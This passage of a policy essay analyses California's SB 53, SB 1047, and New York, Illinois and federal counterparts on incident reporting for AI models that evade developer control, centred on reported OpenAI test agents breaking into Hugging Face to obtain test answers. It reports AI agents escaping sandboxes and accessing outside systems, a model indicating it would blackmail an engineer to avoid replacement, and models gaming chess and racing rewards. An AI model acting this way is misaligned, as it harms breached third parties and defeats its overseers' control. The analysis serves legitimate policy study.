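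By the time the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its later analysis, the categories for model weights and loss of control both required death or bodily injury. This was probably the most important narrowing of the bill for escaped models. The control clause survived the amendments, but an escape that damaged only property now had to cause at least a billion dollars in damage, or also involve deception of the developer, to count as a critical safety incident.

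Senator Scott Wiener has made a stronger claim about his first bill, SB 1047, telling Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the incident because it could apply in several ways. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), partly supports him. Its definition of a safety incident includes autonomous behavior that no user requested and the critical failure of technical controls, and the break-in fits both. An incident did not have to involve deception to be reportable, the reporting rule had no exception for evaluations, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report.

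However, SB 1047 also required that the incident be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", the bill's term for a mass disaster. In one respect this test is harder to meet than SB 53's, because it literally requires an increase in risk, and an attack that Hugging Face has already stopped may reveal a risk of disaster without increasing it. A court might well have read the phrase more loosely, since few incidents would have qualified otherwise. Wiener's claim is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the bill's text alone.

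SB 1047 might have mattered more for what it required before the test began. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, protect it against unauthorized access, and take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The bill's ban on using a model that posed such a risk did not apply to use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would presumably have relied on that exception, and the state could have replied that a badly secured hacking test was not reasonable.

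### Proposals for change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another party's security and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

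The proposed definition describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it would not cover agents that took over the developer's own systems, or a model that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing further. The emphasis on models still in training is also a little misleading about what went wrong. SB 53 already requires reports about models that a developer uses only internally. In OES's view, the break-in fell outside SB 53 because of the law's other conditions.

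Arnold and Llerena propose a broader rule. They argue that the present law is circular because reports are supposed to prompt an investigation, but a developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk until someone has investigated it. Under their proposal, developers would have to report loss of control or the theft of a model even without harm. They would also have to report other events that were unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Developers would then have to report an escape like the one in July without first deciding whether the model had deceived them.

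The obvious drawback is the number of reports. OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A separate lawsuit by four advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that several companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. If each one needed a full report within 15 days, OES would probably receive more than it could review. Arnold and Llerena would let developers report most incidents periodically and combine them in anonymized summaries, and would require fast reports only for the most severe. They would also give an agency power to change the rules and demand details. This seems workable, though the summaries would be useful only if the agency had staff who could tell which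 incidents matter.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) on 10 November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report defends SB 53 as a "critical first step" but calls on California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats how incident information is sorted as one of the choices that will shape how the law works. The writing group included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the state's working group, so concern about the law's reporting extends to people close to its origins.

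A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The department could recommend a different computing threshold each year without considering the rules that excluded the break-in.

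### The position in December 2026

Bonta announced his investigation in August and served the subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office. In his lawsuit, he accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A broader reporting duty would have given the state at least a basic list of those incidents without a subpoena.

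OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Lecher (2026) reports in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the company has also said it is isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and spending more on monitoring. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and no court had yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

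The legislature does not appear to have changed the reporting threshold. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the 2026 session, when it was already doubtful that a bill could pass in time. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes an October hearing where lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. The next legislature convenes on 7 December. A change enacted in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless the legislature passes it as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote.

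## Whether the risk is too speculative, and whether a state should act

Any attempt to amend SB 53 in 2027 will reopen the debate over whether a model evading control is a real enough danger to write into law, and whether California is the right government to legislate against it. People argued about both questions in 2025, but hardly anyone mentioned the control clause, so their positions on the bill are weak evidence of what they thought of the clause.

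### Supporters and opponents in 2025

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed dozens of supporters, including labor unions, the University of California and Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the list. The list also included Redwood Research, which later helped investigate the July 2026 break-in, and the Midas Project, which later filed the complaints against OpenAI.

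The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the amendments of 5 September.

Their complaints were mostly about administration. An analyst for the Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. In a joint letter, CalChamber and its two allies objected to the revenue threshold, the penalties and the quarterly summaries, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. The committee's long extracts from that letter contain no objection to the control clause. The three groups also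 complained that the bill neglected "the very real risks" of dangerous models from small companies, which suggests they did not think catastrophic risk was imaginary.

There has been very little public criticism of the clause itself, from accelerationists (who want AI development to go faster) or anyone else. Technology executives criticized SB 1047 as "science fiction", but that bill had no such clause. A joke in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* comes closest to commenting on the clause's wording. It describes legislators as worried about a model going "semi-sentient" and then quotes the clause. But the clause doesn't mention sentience, and an agent can ignore a stop order without being sentient.

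### The charge of speculation

The best argument against the clause is based on the state's own standard. Evasion easily passes the working group's test of marginal risk because it is a new kind of danger. But when the Assembly committee applied that test, it also asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur". A new risk can still be very unlikely, and in 2025 there was little evidence for this one.

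The committee itself put loss of control among the "less-established" risks and wrote that the danger from rogue or deceptive AI was "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts", partly because the evidence was still limited. A critic could fairly ask why the legislature then listed evasion beside nerve agents and cyberattacks, which have killed people or done damage without AI.

Some researchers had made a broader argument against SB 1047, a bill with much heavier duties than SB 53. Their joint statement, which CalChamber (2024) quoted, attacked the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". The argument also matters for SB 53, because its definition covers only "foreseeable" risks, and a developer can hardly foresee these risks if nobody can forecast them.

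The evidence before lawmakers came from laboratories. Besides the self-copying model and the models that cheated at chess, the committee cited a boat-racing program that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, once worked on. The program learned to score points by driving in circles and crashing into other boats instead of finishing the race. In a more recent experiment, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the working group's June 2025 statement that evidence for loss of control had grown since its March draft. But researchers had set up the blackmail scenario, and none of these models had hurt anyone.

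The objection that the risk is too speculative combines the claim that models won't evade control with the claim that they won't cause a catastrophe if they do. The evidence from 2026 undermines the first claim far more than the second.

### Whether models evade control

Since the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorized access to the live systems of outside organizations, Mission Local reported. Reuters also tied OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents. Few details are public, and in some cases the agents may have entered systems that somebody had left unsecured. Even so, similar failures at three companies are hard to attribute to one company's bad luck or carelessness.

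One reply from sceptics is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Kahn and Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that admitting to such a hack is also "a subtle brag". That explanation doesn't fit the July case well, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI was subpoenaed and sued over it.

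The better reply is that these are ordinary security failures. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab. If he is right, the remedy may be better sandboxes, and talk of rogue AI may distract from it. But the clause covers evasion even when the barrier was weak.

Better sandboxes and training may make evasion rarer, but a company that runs enough agents can still have regular incidents even when the rate per task is low. To use invented figures, suppose a company runs ten million agent tasks a day, one in 10,000 gives the agent a chance to break out of its limits, and agents take 3 percent of those chances. That makes 1,000 chances and 30 breaches a day.

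The first claim is wrong because models do evade their developers' control outside experiments designed to produce that behavior. A law that names this possibility no longer describes something hypothetical.

### Whether evasion leads to mass harm

The sceptics have a stronger case here, because none of the known incidents came close to causing 50 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get test answers. To kill people, an escaped model would also need access to something dangerous, and either a goal or a fault that led it to use that access.

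The sceptics' best current argument is that OpenAI alone counted more than 80 losses of control in testing, and no disaster followed any of them. If evasion easily led to catastrophe, there should be some sign of it by now.

The absence of disasters so far is evidence of safety, but it can't rule out much. If 80 independent incidents produce no disasters, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of disaster per incident is below about 3.7 percent. With 3,000 incidents, the limit drops to about 0.1 percent, which still allows one expected disaster per thousand incidents. These are upper limits, and the true chance may be far lower. But past incidents involved weaker models, most of which controlled nothing vital, so the record may understate the risk of future incidents.

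Both of those conditions are changing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that Anthropic's Mythos model had proved able to find vulnerabilities in most digital infrastructure. Governments are also giving AI agents access to sensitive military and intelligence systems. An agent that evades control in one of those systems or in a hospital network could do much more damage than one looking for test answers.

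Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the people who warned of these risks had been right and "the critics were wrong". He has a strong case on evasion, but the evidence on mass harm supports only the conclusion that a catastrophe is plausible enough to plan for, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is.

Supporters of early action say that legislators can't wait for better evidence. The Assembly committee borrowed the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts. Rules made on thin evidence may turn out useless, but if AI abilities jump suddenly, waiting may leave no time to respond. On its own, this argument would justify a law against almost any imagined disaster. It is stronger for SB 53 because the clause mainly requires large developers to study the risk and publish what they do about it. If the fear proves groundless,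 the state will have wasted some staff time and paperwork. A shutdown mandate or a ban on release would need stronger evidence.

The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors adds that the law can ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. That is a good reason to have the clause, but the reporting rules weaken it. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter argued in 2025 that governments need to hear about losses of control in time to intervene "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". But SB 53 usually requires a developer to report a loss of control only after somebody is hurt.

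### State or federal law

Some people who take the danger seriously still think a state is the wrong government to address it. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren were among the eight California members of Congress who wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Both told Mission Local after the July break-in that they didn't regret the letter. Khanna said it would be better to regulate federally, through an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the reward-based training he blames for the break-in. Neither was discussing SB 53's control clause.

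Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among SB 1047's opponents. The firm has made a constitutional argument against state AI laws in general. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily. A developer sells the same model in all 50 states, so a California rule about how to build it affects customers everywhere.

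This argument looks fairly weak against SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the burden fell on farmers in other states. SB 53 mostly requires documents, and several of the companies it covers are based in California. The argument would be stronger against a state that ordered developers to redesign their models, or against several states with contradictory orders. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) makes the policy version of the argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, saying that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing and that a federal law should replace it.

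The argument from expertise is harder to answer. Arnold and Llerena write that on national security, states will often lack "the resources, expertise, and political legitimacy" to act. Two federal actions in 2026 support their view, since California could not have taken either one. Kahn and Forlini reported that in June, President Trump ordered a classified process for evaluating what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. The government then put temporary export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to switch them off for everyone.

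But federal expertise didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. One of the attacking models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released widely on 9 July after talks with the government about its safeguards. Those talks concerned the public version, while the attack came from an internal test with the filters off. Trump's June order stated expressly that it created no mandatory licensing. Federal officials can act forcefully when they choose to, but no federal statute requires developers to tell them about a model that evades control.

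The main reply to those who prefer federal rules is that Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law. Anthropic made this argument in its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, which agreed that federal regulation would be ideal but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The reply seems right for most of what SB 53 does, because a state needs little expertise to make a company publish its safety plan and follow it. Deciding whether an escape reveals a growing risk of catastrophe takes a great deal of expertise, so the case for a federal agency is strong there.

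### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted the clause, at least in substance. The New Republic attributes the words about evading control to both California's law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, paraphrases Illinois's SB 315 as defining catastrophic risk to include a model "escaping its developer’s control". Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws also define a critical safety incident identically, so the New York and Illinois laws have the same reporting gap as California's.

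The laws differ more in what they require. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to mandate independent safety audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows that New York, unlike California and Illinois, also exempts universities doing academic research.

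This shared template weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier models. The template also has some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that any error in California's wording is now in the other two states' laws too.

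### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Trump administration has since tried other ways to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a White House framework for legislation in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed that July. None of these is a statute, and SB 53 remains in force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

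Only Congress could clearly displace state AI law. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar idea from OpenAI, "reverse federalism", which would write the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states.

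The draft became the FRONTIER Act. Its July version would have blocked new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. But the bill repeats the control clause almost word for word, so it would have moved the clause into federal law and given it more force:

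| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading control is a route to catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control is reportable without injury | No | No | No | Yes, in the summary |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Enacted | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Bill |

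Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, including one that seemed about to evade control with disastrous results. SB 53 gives no official that power. The missing injury condition would also matter, but the federal bill's full text may be narrower, since summaries of SB 53 have wrongly left out the same condition.

Trahan changed her position on pre-emption in November. Her new summary calls for a federal floor, which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the bill does and override weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats take control of the House in January. Pending bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. If they keep the floor and the July definitions, California's control clause would probably survive, but the stricter federal rule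 would replace California's rule that a loss of control is reportable only if somebody is hurt.
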